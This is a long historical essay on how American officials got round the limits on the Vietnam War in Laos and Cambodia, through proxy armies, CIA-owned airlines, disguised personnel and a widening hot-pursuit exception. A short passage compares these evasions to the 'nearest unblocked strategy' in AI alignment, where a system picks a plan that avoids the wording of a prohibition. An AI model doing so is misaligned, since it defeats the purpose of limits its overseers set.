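# Loopholes in self-imposed war limits: Cambodia, Laos and hot pursuit

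## The limits on the American war in Indochina

The Vietnam War set communist North Vietnam and its allies in the South, the Viet Cong, against South Vietnam and the United States. Most of the ground fighting took place in South Vietnam. Laos and Cambodia, both officially neutral, lay along the western side of the two Vietnams. The United States had the troops and aircraft to fight in both countries, but it publicly accepted that it would stay out of them or act there only within limits. A limit is self-imposed when a state accepts it despite having the means to exceed it. Between 1962 and 1973, American forces and people the American government paid fought beyond these limits.

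Keeping the limits put American forces at a disadvantage because of where Laos and Cambodia lie. A demilitarized zone separated North from South Vietnam, and from 1959 the North Vietnamese army went around it on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Baird's *Laos at War* traces this supply route from Khammouane province in Laos across the Cambodian border. Time's *Cambodia Buildup on the Border* reported dozens of camps further south, along Cambodia's 600-mile frontier with South Vietnam. US intelligence classed at least five as major bases, and one lay in the Parrot's Beak, a salient of Cambodian land 40 miles west of Saigon. Troops could rest and resupply in the camps, then return to battle. Soldiers call such a place a sanctuary, meaning territory across a border where a force is safe because its enemy may not attack it.

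### Why the United States held back

In late 1950 American-led forces in Korea drove north towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, and China sent an army into the war. When South Vietnamese troops entered Laos in an American-backed operation in February 1971, the Lao prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, feared that China might respond as it had at the Yalu, according to Time's *The Soft-Sell Invasion*, and President Nixon made a point of describing the operation as no threat to China. It is hard to judge how real the danger was. In June 1963 the Chinese *People's Daily* declared that China would not "look on idly" while others broke the agreements on Laos. Benson, in *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords*, quotes a CIA bulletin of the time whose analysts noticed that the editorial was carefully worded to avoid any commitment to act.

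The Americans had something closer to a bargain with the Soviet Union. During the Geneva conference on Laos, the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his deputy, William Sullivan, reached an informal understanding with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgi Pushkin. According to Country Studies' *The Secret War*, a Library of Congress text, the Soviet Union would not feel compelled to respond to American activities in Laos as long as the United States did not "technically" violate the Geneva agreement. This made the agreement's wording important, because Moscow might tolerate an American act that defeated the agreement's purpose but did not openly breach its terms.

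Harriman also wanted the communist side to take the political blame if the settlement collapsed, and he wanted as much international support as possible if the United States then had to use force. Roger Hilsman, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled the policy as compliance with "both the letter and the spirit" of the agreements. An open American breach would also have embarrassed Britain, which co-chaired the conference with the Soviet Union, and Canada, which sat on the commission that monitored the agreements.

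Public opinion at home mattered more as the war went on. Dominic So's *Stop Talking about Sorrow* describes an American public that by March 1971 was tired of the war and still recovering from the previous year's violent protests. This pressure gave a president reason both to keep the war small and to hide whatever he did to widen it.

### Laos: the Declaration and Protocol of 1962

On 23 July 1962 fourteen countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, signed a Declaration on the Neutrality of Laos and a Protocol to it. In the Declaration they promised to respect Lao neutrality and not to use Lao territory to interfere in other countries. Article 2 of the Protocol required the withdrawal of "foreign regular and irregular troops, foreign para-military formations and foreign military personnel", and Article 4 prohibited their introduction.

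The drafters evidently anticipated evasion. A ban on regular troops alone would have allowed guerrillas and volunteers, and one limited to fighting units would have allowed individual officers attached to another army. Article 1 defined "foreign military personnel" broadly, to include advisers, instructors, technicians, observers and "foreign civilians connected with the supply, maintenance, storing and utilization of war materials". Article 6 prohibited the import of arms, except conventional weapons that the Lao government considered necessary for national defence.

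The Americans hoped these rules would create a buffer. Harriman saw Laos and Cambodia as a cordon between Thailand and Vietnam, and in September 1961 he told Souvanna that closing the Ho Chi Minh Trail was a major American interest. Souvanna replied that once Laos was neutral, "No one will cross Laos from north to south," but he did not explain how he would prevent it.

The International Control Commission, made up of India, Canada and Poland, monitored the agreement but could not enforce it either. The Pathet Lao, the Lao communist movement, would not let its inspectors move freely in the territory it held, and the Polish delegate blocked permanent inspection teams at the most sensitive points. In April 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Harriman that he could not make the communist signatories comply. After that, nobody outside Laos could hold any party to its promises, so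 any American compliance with the Protocol was voluntary.

### Cambodia: a neutral country and an American order

Cambodia had no equivalent of the 1962 Protocol. At the 1954 Geneva conference, it had promised not to join military alliances that conflicted with the United Nations Charter, and not to host foreign bases unless its security was threatened. It later formally declared itself neutral in the war. The Charter forbids force against another state's territory, and Heller and Moyn, in *The Vietnam War and International Law*, give two exceptions in its text: authorization by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack.

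The main day-to-day limit on American commanders near the border was their own government's rules of engagement, which set when they could fire and where they could go. The officials who issue such rules can change them quickly and in secret, which they cannot do with a treaty or a statute.

Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, could not enforce his own neutrality. In April 1966 President Johnson's staff asked the State Department whether an envoy might persuade him to keep the Vietnamese communists out. Bundy (1966), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for East Asian Affairs*, advised that the mission would fail. The Cambodian army could not patrol the frontier, let alone control it. It had secret orders to prevent incursions and sometimes drove back small groups, but Bundy knew of no case in which it had resisted a large one. Sihanouk also could not be seen to help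 South Vietnam, because he expected the communists to win in Southeast Asia and looked to China for protection against Vietnam and Thailand, which he regarded as Cambodia's ancient enemies.

He publicly maintained that the communists did not use Cambodian soil at all. He pointed to American reporters who had looked and found no evidence, and he repeatedly asked the Control Commission to police the border. The Americans supported the request, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland opposed it and India did not act. Bundy also had reservations about a larger commission, listing among its risks that it might do little to hinder the communists and "would tie our hands".

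Bundy also warned that if an envoy even hinted at a change in the American rules of engagement, Sihanouk would publicise it, appeal to China and invite international condemnation. Walt Rostow, Johnson's special assistant, passed the memorandum on but added that if the United States one day had to operate across the border, "our record would be better", apparently meaning if it had tried diplomacy first.

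Statutes came last. Between 1969 and 1973 Congress passed a series of laws that restricted where American forces could fight.

### North Vietnam's breaches

North Vietnam signed the 1962 agreement and broke it from the start. Nixon gave the official American account in a statement on 6 March 1970 (reproduced by The American Presidency Project). He said that 666 Americans who had been assisting the Lao government left under the Commission's supervision, while North Vietnam sent 40 men out through the checkpoints and kept more than 6,000 in the country. Baird gives the American withdrawal as 433 military personnel, a narrower category. Benson cites an estimate of about 5,000 North Vietnamese troops in mid-May 1963, there to protect the cross-border trails and support the Pathet Lao. Nixon put the number at 33,000 in mid-1967, 46,000 in mid-1968, 55,000 in mid-1969 and 67,000 in March 1970.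 He also said that more than half a million North Vietnamese soldiers had gone down the Trail since 1964.

Some people disputed these numbers. James McCartney, a reporter in the Lao capital, Vientiane, found American embassy officials astonished by the 67,000 figure. According to his story, kept in a CIA file of press clippings (1970), the embassy's official estimate the day before Nixon spoke was 50,000, with no sign of a large build-up. A critic in The New York Review of Books called Nixon's history of the conflict "grossly misleading" and pointed to the sharp escalation of the American air war in Laos during 1969. The dispute mattered because Nixon was using the build-up to defend the American role, but it did not affect whether the agreement had been breached. Even the embassy's figure meant that tens of thousands of foreign regular soldiers were in a country that all foreign troops were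 supposed to have left.

The number of communist troops in Cambodia is harder to establish. *Time* reported up to 20,000 men operating from the border camps. A CIA assessment gives a combat strength of 20,000 to 25,000 after the communist divisions moved deeper into the country in spring 1970, and *Laos and Cambodia*, from a later foreign policy report by Nixon, gives a total of more than 50,000 North Vietnamese and Viet Cong. These last two figures may be compatible, because the CIA figure covers only combat strength. *SNIE 57-67*, a 1967 American intelligence estimate, judged that the communists could move extensively through the forested uplands along the border without the Cambodian authorities detecting them. The communists also received weapons through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Mobley, in *Cambodia's Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, concludes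 that CIA analysts underestimated this traffic and that military intelligence officers in Vietnam were more accurate.

The American government could have announced that North Vietnam's conduct released it from the 1962 agreement on Laos. Heller and Moyn describe how the State Department's legal adviser made a similar argument about the 1954 agreement on Vietnam, justifying the larger American effort after 1961 by North Vietnam's prior "material breaches". But successive administrations continued to profess respect for the Laos settlement, partly because of Souvanna. His government still received some Soviet support, his neutral standing depended on not appearing to be an American ally, and he insisted on secrecy. Baird writes that the American ambassador's task soon became appearing to follow the accords without doing so.

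The agreement still shaped American planning. In June 1963, after communist attacks on Souvanna's neutralist army, President Kennedy reviewed a three-phase programme. The first phase involved modest increases in Lao forces. According to Benson, the second slightly exceeded Geneva's limits, and the third would have brought in American combat troops. On 19 June Kennedy approved the first phase and parts of a revised second phase, including more teams of Thai police advisers and operations by South Vietnamese special forces in southern Laos.

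### Letter and purpose

The letter of a limit is what its words forbid, and its purpose is what the people who accepted it meant to prevent. The Protocol, for example, forbade foreign soldiers in Laos in order to keep the country out of other people's wars. A loophole is an action that the letter allows, or arguably allows, but that defeats the purpose.

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a *nearest unblocked strategy* is the plan that most resembles a forbidden one but is not covered by the prohibition. A system may choose it because it serves the goal almost as well. Arbital's reference article *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that humans are poor analogies for algorithms, but compares the problem to people obeying the letter of a law rather than its spirit. There is a long record of people doing so under the limits in Laos and Cambodia.

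Not everything that American officials did in the two countries was a loophole, however, and it helps to keep three kinds of conduct apart.

Some acts complied with the letter of the agreement. The United States supplied conventional arms that Souvanna's government had requested for national defence, which Article 6 allowed.

Other acts rested on a contested reading of the law. On 30 April 1970 Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia and told the public, "This is not an invasion of Cambodia" (quoted in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *46 Years Ago*, 2016). His reason was that North Vietnamese forces completely controlled the areas under attack. The State Department's legal adviser, John Stevenson, gave a fuller argument. He conceded that the Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack and that Cambodia had attacked nobody, but argued that a country at war may act on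 neutral soil to stop its enemy from using it when the neutral state "cannot or will not" do so. Abram Chayes, who had held the same post under Kennedy, publicly rejected this. The dispute was over whether self-defence can justify force on the territory of a state that bears no responsibility for the attack. Heller and Moyn note that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had both accepted that it cannot.

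A concealed breach breaks a limit outright and is hidden so that the limit appears to be kept. The clearest example is the bombing of Cambodia that Nixon secretly ordered in March 1969. Stevenson's argument, if sound, might make that bombing lawful, but the government was still professing to respect Cambodian neutrality while its aircraft bombed the country. Secrecy also prevents Congress, allies and other lawyers from answering a contested legal reading, as they could if it were defended in public.

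Each act has to be judged separately. Country Studies maintains that American support for Souvanna was not, "technically speaking", a violation of the Protocol, because it involved no military alliance and no American bases or ground troops. This argument is an adequate defence of the arms shipments. It is much weaker for the CIA men who advised Lao guerrillas and the civilian companies that flew in their supplies, because Article 1 extended the ban to foreign advisers and to civilians who handled war material.

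## Laos: avoiding a ban on foreign troops by changing who fought

*At War in the Shadow of Vietnam* (Castle, 1991) records that the last 127 members of the American military advisory group in Laos formally left on 6 October 1962, a day before the deadline for foreign troops to go. Harriman let the CIA keep two men in the country to check whether the communists were leaving too. By the end of 1963, some 20,000 guerrillas in Laos had weapons and American support.

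Blaufarb (1972) described the policy candidly in *Organizing and Managing Unconventional War in Laos, 1962-1970*, a study for the Pentagon that was secret at the time. American officials believed that keeping Laos independent and neutral required "limited and carefully controlled departures" from the Protocol. They wanted the departures to be few and inconspicuous, and they discussed them with Souvanna first. The embassy in Vientiane therefore had to do everything a military advisory group does, and part of what a military command does, without an avowed military presence. It found other people to do this work, some of whom fell outside the wording of the Protocol and some of whom only appeared to.

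### Hmong soldiers in place of American infantry

Articles 2 and 4 banned only foreign troops. The Hmong, a people of the northern highlands, lived in Laos, so a Hmong army broke neither article, no matter how much the Americans paid for it.

The Hmong army predated the Protocol. James Lair, a CIA officer who had trained Thai police, met Vang Pao, a Hmong officer in the Lao army. Vang Pao said he had to either fight the communists or leave the country, and that he could raise 10,000 men if the Americans supplied the weapons. President Eisenhower, who wanted to avoid sending American troops, agreed to a trial. *CIA Air Operations in Laos, 1955-1974* (Leary, 1999) reports that in January 1961 aircraft delivered arms for the first 300 recruits, who had three days' training in using them and laying ambushes. By July, more than 9,000 Hmong were equipped for guerrilla war.

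During the Geneva talks, American officials argued about what to do with this force, which no longer suited a policy of neutrality. They decided to leave it able to defend itself for short periods, and arranged to resume their support if the communists attacked. They told Souvanna, who did not object. For a time the supply planes carried only food. As the Hmong ran short of ammunition, William Colby, who headed the CIA's Far East division, pressed Harriman to let the arms flights resume. Harriman reluctantly allowed one, for defensive purposes only, and then others. He personally approved each flight and its cargo.

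Defence came to include offensive operations. In spring 1963 the embassy sent Hmong fighters to the hills around the Plain of Jars, a strategic plateau in the north, to help the neutralist commander Kong Le escape a communist-backed attack. By the end of the year the Hmong were blowing up North Vietnamese supply depots, ambushing trucks and mining roads.

Blaufarb writes that the CIA got the job of running this army "because of the Geneva Accords". CIA officers wore no uniform and belonged to none of the armed services. The ban did not cover the Hmong soldiers, but the officers who trained, advised and directed them were still foreign military personnel under Article 1, as were the Thai specialists who worked beside the officers and could talk to the tribesmen.

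An openly acknowledged civilian aid programme helped keep the Hmong fighting. A village usually joined Vang Pao as a whole. In return, USAID, the American aid agency, promised to fly the villagers out if the enemy drove them from their homes, and to feed them until they had grown two rice crops. It also dropped rice to villages whose men were away fighting. Blaufarb calls this refugee relief a "quite essential element" of the tribal programme. Feeding refugees did not violate the Protocol, and without that help the men would have been much less willing to serve away from home.

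The Hmong also took the casualties that American infantry would have taken. Between January and May 1968 they lost more than 1,000 men, and a recruiting drive found only 300 replacements. Leary reports that 30 per cent of the replacements were 10 to 14 years old, another 30 per cent 15 or 16, and the rest over 35. Edgar Buell, the American who ran the relief programme, said the men between those ages were all dead.

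### Civilian airlines in place of military transport

The highlands had almost no roads, so an army there depended on aircraft. Stationing an American air force transport squadron in Laos would have meant bringing in "foreign military personnel", so two American companies did the flying instead. The larger, Air America, operated like an ordinary airline. The Federal Aviation Agency regulated it, and its pilots had to meet the standard civilian qualifications, but the CIA secretly owned it. By the summer of 1970, Air America had about 50 transport planes and 30 helicopters assigned to Laos. That year it delivered 46 million pounds of food, mostly rice.

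Castle, who went through the contract files, found that American air force officers in Japan and Thailand had negotiated and managed most of Air America's contracts for flying in Laos. The American army and air force also lent the company planes. Country Studies, by contrast, describes the supply flights as the work of civilian companies "under charter to Souvanna Phouma's government".

The crews were not always civilians. In 1961, before the Protocol existed, President Kennedy transferred 14 Marine Corps helicopters to Air America, and about half of their first pilots and mechanics were serving members of the armed forces. The slang for giving a serviceman a civilian identity was "sheep-dipping". Most of these men stayed with the company after the military discharged them.

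Some of the company's work was combat. In May 1964, Air America pilots attacked targets on the Plain of Jars in T-28s, light propeller-driven aircraft with Lao markings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll* (2006). One of the pilots told Castle that the CIA paid $50 in cash for each mission.

Souvanna was uneasy about the airline at first because it had a reputation as a paramilitary arm of the American government. He asked it to leave as soon as the Americans could find a replacement, but dropped the request after he lost hope of cooperation from the Pathet Lao. In November 1963 a helicopter pilot, Harry Casterlin, told his parents not to believe reports that he was carrying only rice, because "wars aren't won by rice".

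His distinction also matters under Article 1. Its ban on civilians who handled war materials applied to a pilot on a day he flew ammunition, but not on a day he flew rice to refugees.

### Retired officers and a staff in Thailand

A military advisory group works out what an allied army needs, orders it, distributes it and trains the troops to use it. In Laos the Americans divided these tasks between two offices.

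The first was the Requirements Office, a section of the aid mission in Vientiane with about thirty staff, all retired American officers and sergeants. It worked out what the Lao forces needed, ordered the supplies and arranged their distribution. The United States had done something similar in 1955, a year after an earlier Geneva agreement, when it set up a Programs Evaluation Office inside its aid mission to handle military aid and staffed it with reserve and retired officers. The drafters of 1962 may well have had that office in mind when they wrote the ban on such civilians. The wording of the ban also describes the Requirements Office almost exactly. Article 1 therefore still covered retired officers, even though they no longer belonged to "regular troops".

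The other office was in Thailand, as a branch of the American military advisory group there. It had 39 officers, 78 enlisted men and four civilians, most of them in Bangkok. They planned each year's military aid, stockpiled the equipment and arranged for Lao soldiers to train in Thailand. Blaufarb notes that they almost never visited Laos, because they formed a military organization "of the type explicitly forbidden in the Accords". Articles 2 and 4 governed who could be in Laos, so a staff that remained in Bangkok complied with them to the letter while doing much of the work that the ban was supposed to end. This makes the arrangement a loophole in the strict sense.

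The CIA used the border in the same way. It ran the fighting from Udorn, an air base in Thailand 40 miles south of Vientiane, where its command centre stood next to Air America's parking apron. Thai pilots flew T-28s with Lao markings in support of the Hmong and returned at night to Udorn, where American airmen maintained and armed the planes. Moving the base to Thailand made these missions harder to see, but the pilots were still foreign, as were the Thai battalions that the United States later paid to fight on the ground.

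### Pilots in civilian clothes

Embassies normally have a few military attachés, officers who report on the host country's forces. The American embassy in Vientiane had far more, including American servicemen in civilian clothes who joined as additional "attachés" under a programme called Project 404. In September 1969, 218 military personnel in Laos were doing attachés' work and advising Lao commanders, and Blaufarb counts a further 91 air force men. They were not supposed to take part in combat.

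The Ravens, a group of air force pilots known by their call sign, were forward air controllers, who fly over a battlefield and direct attacking aircraft to their targets. On paper they belonged to an air force wing in Thailand, which had "loaned" them to the air attaché in Vientiane, but they flew from Long Tieng, Vang Pao's headquarters, and from other bases in Laos. They wore civilian clothes, and Country Studies says that military pilots on such missions had their names deleted from Defense Department rosters. American officials often described pilots who died or were captured in Laos as lost "in Southeast Asia".

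The Ravens were a concealed breach of the ban, because any plausible reading of "foreign military personnel" includes a serving air force officer who directs air strikes from an airstrip in Laos. The civilian clothes and altered rosters only made it harder for outsiders to learn that he was there. The concealment also made official statements unreliable. In March 1970, Nixon claimed that no American stationed in Laos had ever died in ground combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some 27 Americans had been killed there in the previous year alone.

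### Sullivan's two rules

William Sullivan, who had been Harriman's deputy at Geneva, was ambassador in Vientiane from late 1964 to March 1969. According to Leary, Sullivan imposed two conditions on his subordinates. They had to keep up the fiction of the Geneva agreement, to avoid embarrassing the Lao government or the Soviet Union, with which he and Harriman had reached their understanding. They also could not involve regular American ground troops.

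Sullivan's power came partly from the Protocol. In May 1961 Kennedy had written to all American ambassadors, putting them in charge of every American agency in their countries, but not of forces under a military commander in the field. The Protocol ruled out any such commander in Laos, which left Sullivan, a civilian, in charge of the war. He later told a Senate committee that many duties of the military chain of command had fallen to him as a result. Officials in Washington were preoccupied with Vietnam and mostly let him make his own decisions. He told Blaufarb that he had received about three instructions in four and a half years.

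Sullivan used this power to restrain the war as well as to run it. Assigning anyone involved in military activity to Laos needed his approval, as did any change in the size of the Lao forces, any Lao offensive that required American air support, and the ground rules for patrols entering from South Vietnam. For many years the CIA could not bring in any lethal weapon without the ambassador's personal approval. In late 1965 Sullivan refused to arm villagers south of Sam Neua, the Pathet Lao capital, who wanted to join Vang Pao, because he thought their land was too exposed to hold. The embassy also regularly turned down Vang Pao's plans to retake the Plain of Jars.

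Air strikes went through a longer procedure. The air force treated Laos as two zones. Commanders in Saigon ran the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the south-east, and a separate campaign called Barrel Roll supported the ground war in the north. Planned strikes in the north usually began with information from prisoners and Hmong patrols. The American agencies involved reviewed each proposed target and sent it to the Lao defence ministry, and then to the air force headquarters in Udorn and Saigon. The ambassador personally reviewed every planned target in both zones. When there was no time for this review, a forward air controller could call in a strike under rules the embassy had agreed to.

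Ambassador Sullivan could block a strike but not order one. The air force decided how many aircraft to send, and Sullivan argued constantly about this with General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force. Sullivan wanted a wing of propeller aircraft under his own control, but Momyer refused. Senior officers began calling Sullivan the "field marshal".

The system came under strain when President Johnson halted the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, which freed hundreds of aircraft for other targets. As more North Vietnamese troops arrived, the embassy began to accept strikes on military targets in or near towns. Bombing obliterated Xieng Khouangville, Phongsavan and several other towns. Blaufarb calls the bombing of civilians an "unfortunate excess" in a closely controlled programme, and attributes the destruction to relaxed rules and the number of aircraft rather than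 to a deliberate decision. He also asks whether fewer, more precise strikes might have had the same military effect. Sullivan's second rule kept American infantry out of Laos, but neither of his rules limited the amount of American bombing.

### Lima Site 85

The airstrips that served the Hmong were called Lima Sites. Lima Site 85 lay by Phou Pha Thi, a flat-topped mountain about 5,000 feet high with sheer sides, near the border with North Vietnam. Hmong forces held the mountain. In 1966 the embassy let the air force install a radio beacon on the summit to help American aircraft navigate to North Vietnam. The air force later added a radar so controllers there could guide bombers to their targets at night and through cloud.

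The station needed skilled American technicians, and Article 1 specifically covered technicians. The air force therefore released the men from service and Lockheed, the aircraft manufacturer, hired them, on the understanding that they would return to the air force afterwards. This gave the government plausible deniability, meaning that it could deny its part in the operation by describing the men as company employees. The pretence mattered little inside the government. Blaufarb, writing for officials with security clearances, calls the men "USAF personnel".

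Changing employers did not solve the legal problem either, because a radar for aiming bombs is hard to describe as anything but war material. The station also went against the Declaration's promise not to use Lao territory to interfere in other countries, since it was meant to help bomb North Vietnam.

Sullivan's rule against ground troops meant that no American infantry could guard the site. Its defence rested largely on Hmong irregulars and the cliffs. In the dry season of early 1968 North Vietnam sent major new forces into Laos, and on 11 March they overran the station after a small party of commandos climbed the mountain during the night. Blaufarb puts the loss at fourteen air force men, but a later official count is lower. When President Obama awarded a posthumous Medal of Honor to Richard Etchberger, one of the technicians, in 2010, he said that seven of the nineteen men on the mountain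 had got out alive, which makes twelve dead.

### The scale of the war

Blaufarb says the irregular forces in Laos peaked at about 30,000, including 22,000 under Vang Pao. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 40,000 for the Hmong infantry alone by 1968. The lower figure seems safer, because Blaufarb wrote during the war and had access to the officials who ran the programme. Country Studies states that the CIA never had more than 225 people involved, fewer than one for every hundred fighters, and that about fifty of them were case officers, who dealt directly with the guerrillas.

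The air war grew much faster than the staff on the ground. By Leary's account, American aircraft flew 10 to 20 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) a day from 1965 to 1968, and the rate peaked at 300 a day in 1969. Blaufarb gives 15,144 attack sorties over northern Laos in fiscal year 1969 and 42,279 in fiscal year 1970, or about 116 a day in the second year. The annual total for all of Laos, including the Ho Chi Minh Trail and flights of every kind, reached about 170,000 in 1970. In Vientiane in 2016, President Obama said that the United States had dropped more than two million tons of bombs on the country between 1964 and 1973.

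Blaufarb estimates that the effort in Laos, excluding the bombing, cost at most $260 million in fiscal year 1970, when the war in Vietnam was costing tens of billions.

### Was there "technically" no violation?

Country Studies argues that American support was not a violation, partly because Laos contained no American bases or ground troops. This is correct about ground troops if the term means infantry units, but the claim about bases is hard to reconcile with Lima Site 85 or with the air force contingent covertly stationed at Long Tieng.

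The American advisers, technicians and pilots in Laos would have broken the ban on foreign military personnel even without bases or infantry. Country Studies mentions the American pilots in civilian clothes and the CIA advisers with Vang Pao's guerrillas in the same paragraph as its claim. Blaufarb writes of "departures" from the terms, and Castle of American "violations". Castle argues that Sullivan's secrecy gave Souvanna and the Soviet Union the political cover they needed to ignore the violations.

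A better defence is that the Lao government asked for help. Souvanna requested equipment and supplies for his army, and later aircraft for his air force. According to Blaufarb, the official reasoning was that the United States was justified in departing from the terms because North Vietnam had violated them on a massive scale, especially since the Lao government had requested and authorized the American action on condition that it stay secret. This reasoning defends breaking the terms, so it can't also be used to show that the United States complied with them.

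Souvanna's consent is still a defense against the charge that the United States was violating Lao sovereignty. North Vietnam could not use the same defense, since its troops were fighting the Lao government. His consent also helps justify the arms deliveries under Article 6.

An invitation from the Lao government is a weaker justification for the people who came with the weapons. Articles 2 and 4 covered foreign personnel whether or not anyone had invited them, and the United States had made its promise to all the other signatories as well as to Laos. There was also a practical reason not to exempt invited troops, since North Vietnam would have claimed the exemption too. On 7 October 1962, the day of the deadline, its official news agency announced that all the Vietnamese military personnel in Laos had gone home, and added that they had originally come "at the request of the Royal Lao Government".

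## Hot pursuit: how a narrow exception grew

In Laos the Americans got round a ban on foreign troops mainly by using other people in place of their own soldiers. Along the Cambodian border their own infantry was already fighting, sometimes within yards of a frontier it was not supposed to cross, and commanders there wanted an exception. Hot pursuit, which means following an enemy across a border during an ongoing engagement, was an obvious candidate. The term comes from the law of the sea, where it is an established right with strict conditions.

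### The rule at sea

On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it. Reuland, in *The Customary Right of Hot Pursuit Onto the High Seas*, describes hot pursuit as an exception to this rule. If a foreign ship is suspected of an offence in a state's waters and flees to the high seas to avoid arrest, the state may chase and seize it.

Article 111 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets out the conditions for hot pursuit at sea. The chase must start while the foreign ship is in waters where the coastal state has the relevant rights. The pursuer must first signal the ship to stop, from close enough for the crew to see or hear the signal. Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked government craft may take part. The chase must be continuous, although an aircraft may hand over to a ship. Merely sighting a suspect ship does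 not justify arresting it later. The right ends as soon as the fleeing ship enters the territorial sea of its own country or of a third one. A state that stops a ship outside its territorial sea without meeting the conditions owes compensation for any loss.

Most of these conditions concern facts that a court can check afterwards, such as where the ship was and whether the pursuer signalled.

Most lawyers find no right of hot pursuit on land, because a soldier who chases an enemy over a land border enters another state's territory. At sea, the chase can cross the high seas, which belong to no state, but must stop at another state's territorial sea. The chapter *Hot Pursuit* concludes that customary law recognises the right at sea but has not yet recognised one on land or in the air. An army that crosses a border therefore needs some other justification, usually self-defence under the United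 Nations Charter.

In practice, governments may tolerate a real chase. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can States Invoke 'Hot Pursuit' to Hunt Rebels?* quotes Michael Scharf, a law professor, on American troops in Iraq who chase attackers back over the Syrian border. He thought that "no one will ever complain about that", but that invading without an actual pursuit would stretch the law.

### The Yalu, 1950

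The United States had considered hot pursuit by air in Korea. In November 1950 communist jets based in Manchuria began attacking American aircraft near the Yalu. When a fight went badly, their pilots flew back across the river, where the Americans were forbidden to follow. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, complained that the restrictions on him gave the enemy "a complete sanctuary". In an order published in the State Department's records, Washington told him to take "extreme care" to avoid violating Manchurian territory and airspace, because it wanted to keep the fighting inside Korea.

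The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, proposed letting pilots chase attacking aircraft six or eight miles into Manchuria. The request was narrow because pilots could cross the border only when pursuing an attacker and had to turn back after a set distance. The defence secretary, George Marshall, approved it and later testified that President Truman and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had shared his view.

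American officials were reluctant to act without the other countries that had forces in Korea, so Acheson had his ambassadors ask several key governments about hot pursuit. All of them objected, and Washington shelved the idea. State Department records show that France made a point of confirming that its diplomat's comments on hot pursuit were its official position. Another government feared that a unilateral American decision would support the Soviet charge that the United Nations was a front for the United States.

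During the same weeks, France proposed a resolution assuring China that the United Nations regarded its border as "inviolate". The Joint Chiefs opposed the word because it implied that their forces would not cross it under any conditions. A similar word caused difficulty in Cambodia in 1968, but by then the State Department's lawyers had found a way to accept it.

### The narrow opinion on Cambodia

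An opinion on Cambodia from the office of Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser under President Johnson, survives in a dissertation by the historian Brian Cuddy. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller quotes the dissertation at length in a 2019 Opinio Juris blog post, *The Earliest Invocation of "Unwilling or Unable"*. The opinion began with forces "locked in close combat". If one side entered neutral territory, the other might have to defend itself by returning fire across the border, or even by moving troops over it "during an engagement". According to the opinion, this was especially likely in air combat, because aircraft move so fast, and in remote areas where the neutral country had no troops available to disarm and intern the intruders.

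This permission resembled the right of hot pursuit at sea, except that the pursuer could enter another country. Its justification was self-defence, so it lasted only as long as the danger from that engagement. It did not cover a planned attack on a camp from which nobody was firing.

Meeker set a stricter test for strikes on communist bases in Cambodia, which he considered illegal unless the Cambodian government was complicit in the attacks launched from them. Failing to stop the attacks was not enough. The intelligence dispute over weapons passing through Sihanoukville may have had some legal importance, since official Cambodian help with the shipments would have been evidence of complicity.

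According to Cuddy, senior American officers and diplomats in South Vietnam kept pressing for deeper strikes, and the Johnson administration repeatedly refused. It cited its lawyers' advice but also weighed political and strategic considerations, so it is hard to tell how much the legal opinion alone restrained it. Still, Meeker's view stood until Johnson left office, and it gave officials in Washington a reason to refuse requests from the field.

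### What Sihanouk allowed

On 3 January 1968 Sihanouk said in a statement that he would not send his army of 35,000 men against American troops who chased communist forces from Vietnam into Cambodia's border jungles. The Press' *Cambodia Grants U.S. 'Hot Pursuit' Rights* (1968) treated this as permission.

Sihanouk's actual words conceded less. He said that his refusal to oppose hot pursuit was in no way an invitation to cross the border, and that he would fight if the Americans seized Cambodian territory and would not give it back. His promise not to resist a temporary chase was useful to American commanders, but it left him free to protest any particular crossing. He also had reason to avoid giving formal consent. He said that "Left-oriented" foreign friends had advised him to fight the Americans, and North Vietnam and China had apparently opposed his policy.

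A few days later, in *Information Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Meeker) to Secretary of State Rusk*, Meeker advised that the United States could issue a declaration that Cambodia wanted, recognising its frontiers as "inviolable". He reasoned that the declaration would not endorse Cambodia's version of disputed stretches of the border. It would also leave the United States free to cross temporarily for "a legitimate reason—such as self-defense", and he thought Sihanouk's recent statements seemed to accept this. Meeker concluded that the declaration would commit the United States to nothing beyond what the Charter already required.

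Cambodia would have received a promise that contained the same exception as before. In Meeker's defence, he wanted the exception made clear to everyone, including Sihanouk. If both sides know about an exception, it is a term of the agreement, and neither can fairly call its use a trick. But his phrase was looser than his office's earlier opinion, because "such as" left room for other reasons and he did not mention an engagement.

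### The Bowles mission

Chester Bowles, the American ambassador to India, held talks in the Cambodian capital, Phnom Penh, from 9 to 12 January and described the outcome in *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. Sihanouk agreed to ask the International Control Commission to strengthen its operation with mobile inspection teams, fixed posts and helicopters. He also asked the Americans to tell him where they suspected communist units were, and promised that his army would inspect those places and remove any intruders.

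In return Son Sann, who led the Cambodian delegation, wanted "flat assurances" that American and South Vietnamese forces would not intrude again. He listed Cambodian casualties and damage, and at one point said his government would not deliver Sihanouk's request to the Commission without an agreement on this. Bowles refused, saying that the United States regretted past incidents and did not intend to infringe on Cambodian territory, but could not guarantee there would be no more incidents so close to a war. "Hot pursuit, we said, is not an issue," he reported. After considerable discussion, the Cambodians accepted the American position.

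The Cambodians could have taken that sentence to mean that the Americans did not intend to chase anyone over the border, while the Americans could have meant that the subject needed no discussion because Sihanouk had already said he would not resist. The joint communiqué was no more exact. It said that the United States would do "everything possible" to avoid aggression, incidents and accidents.

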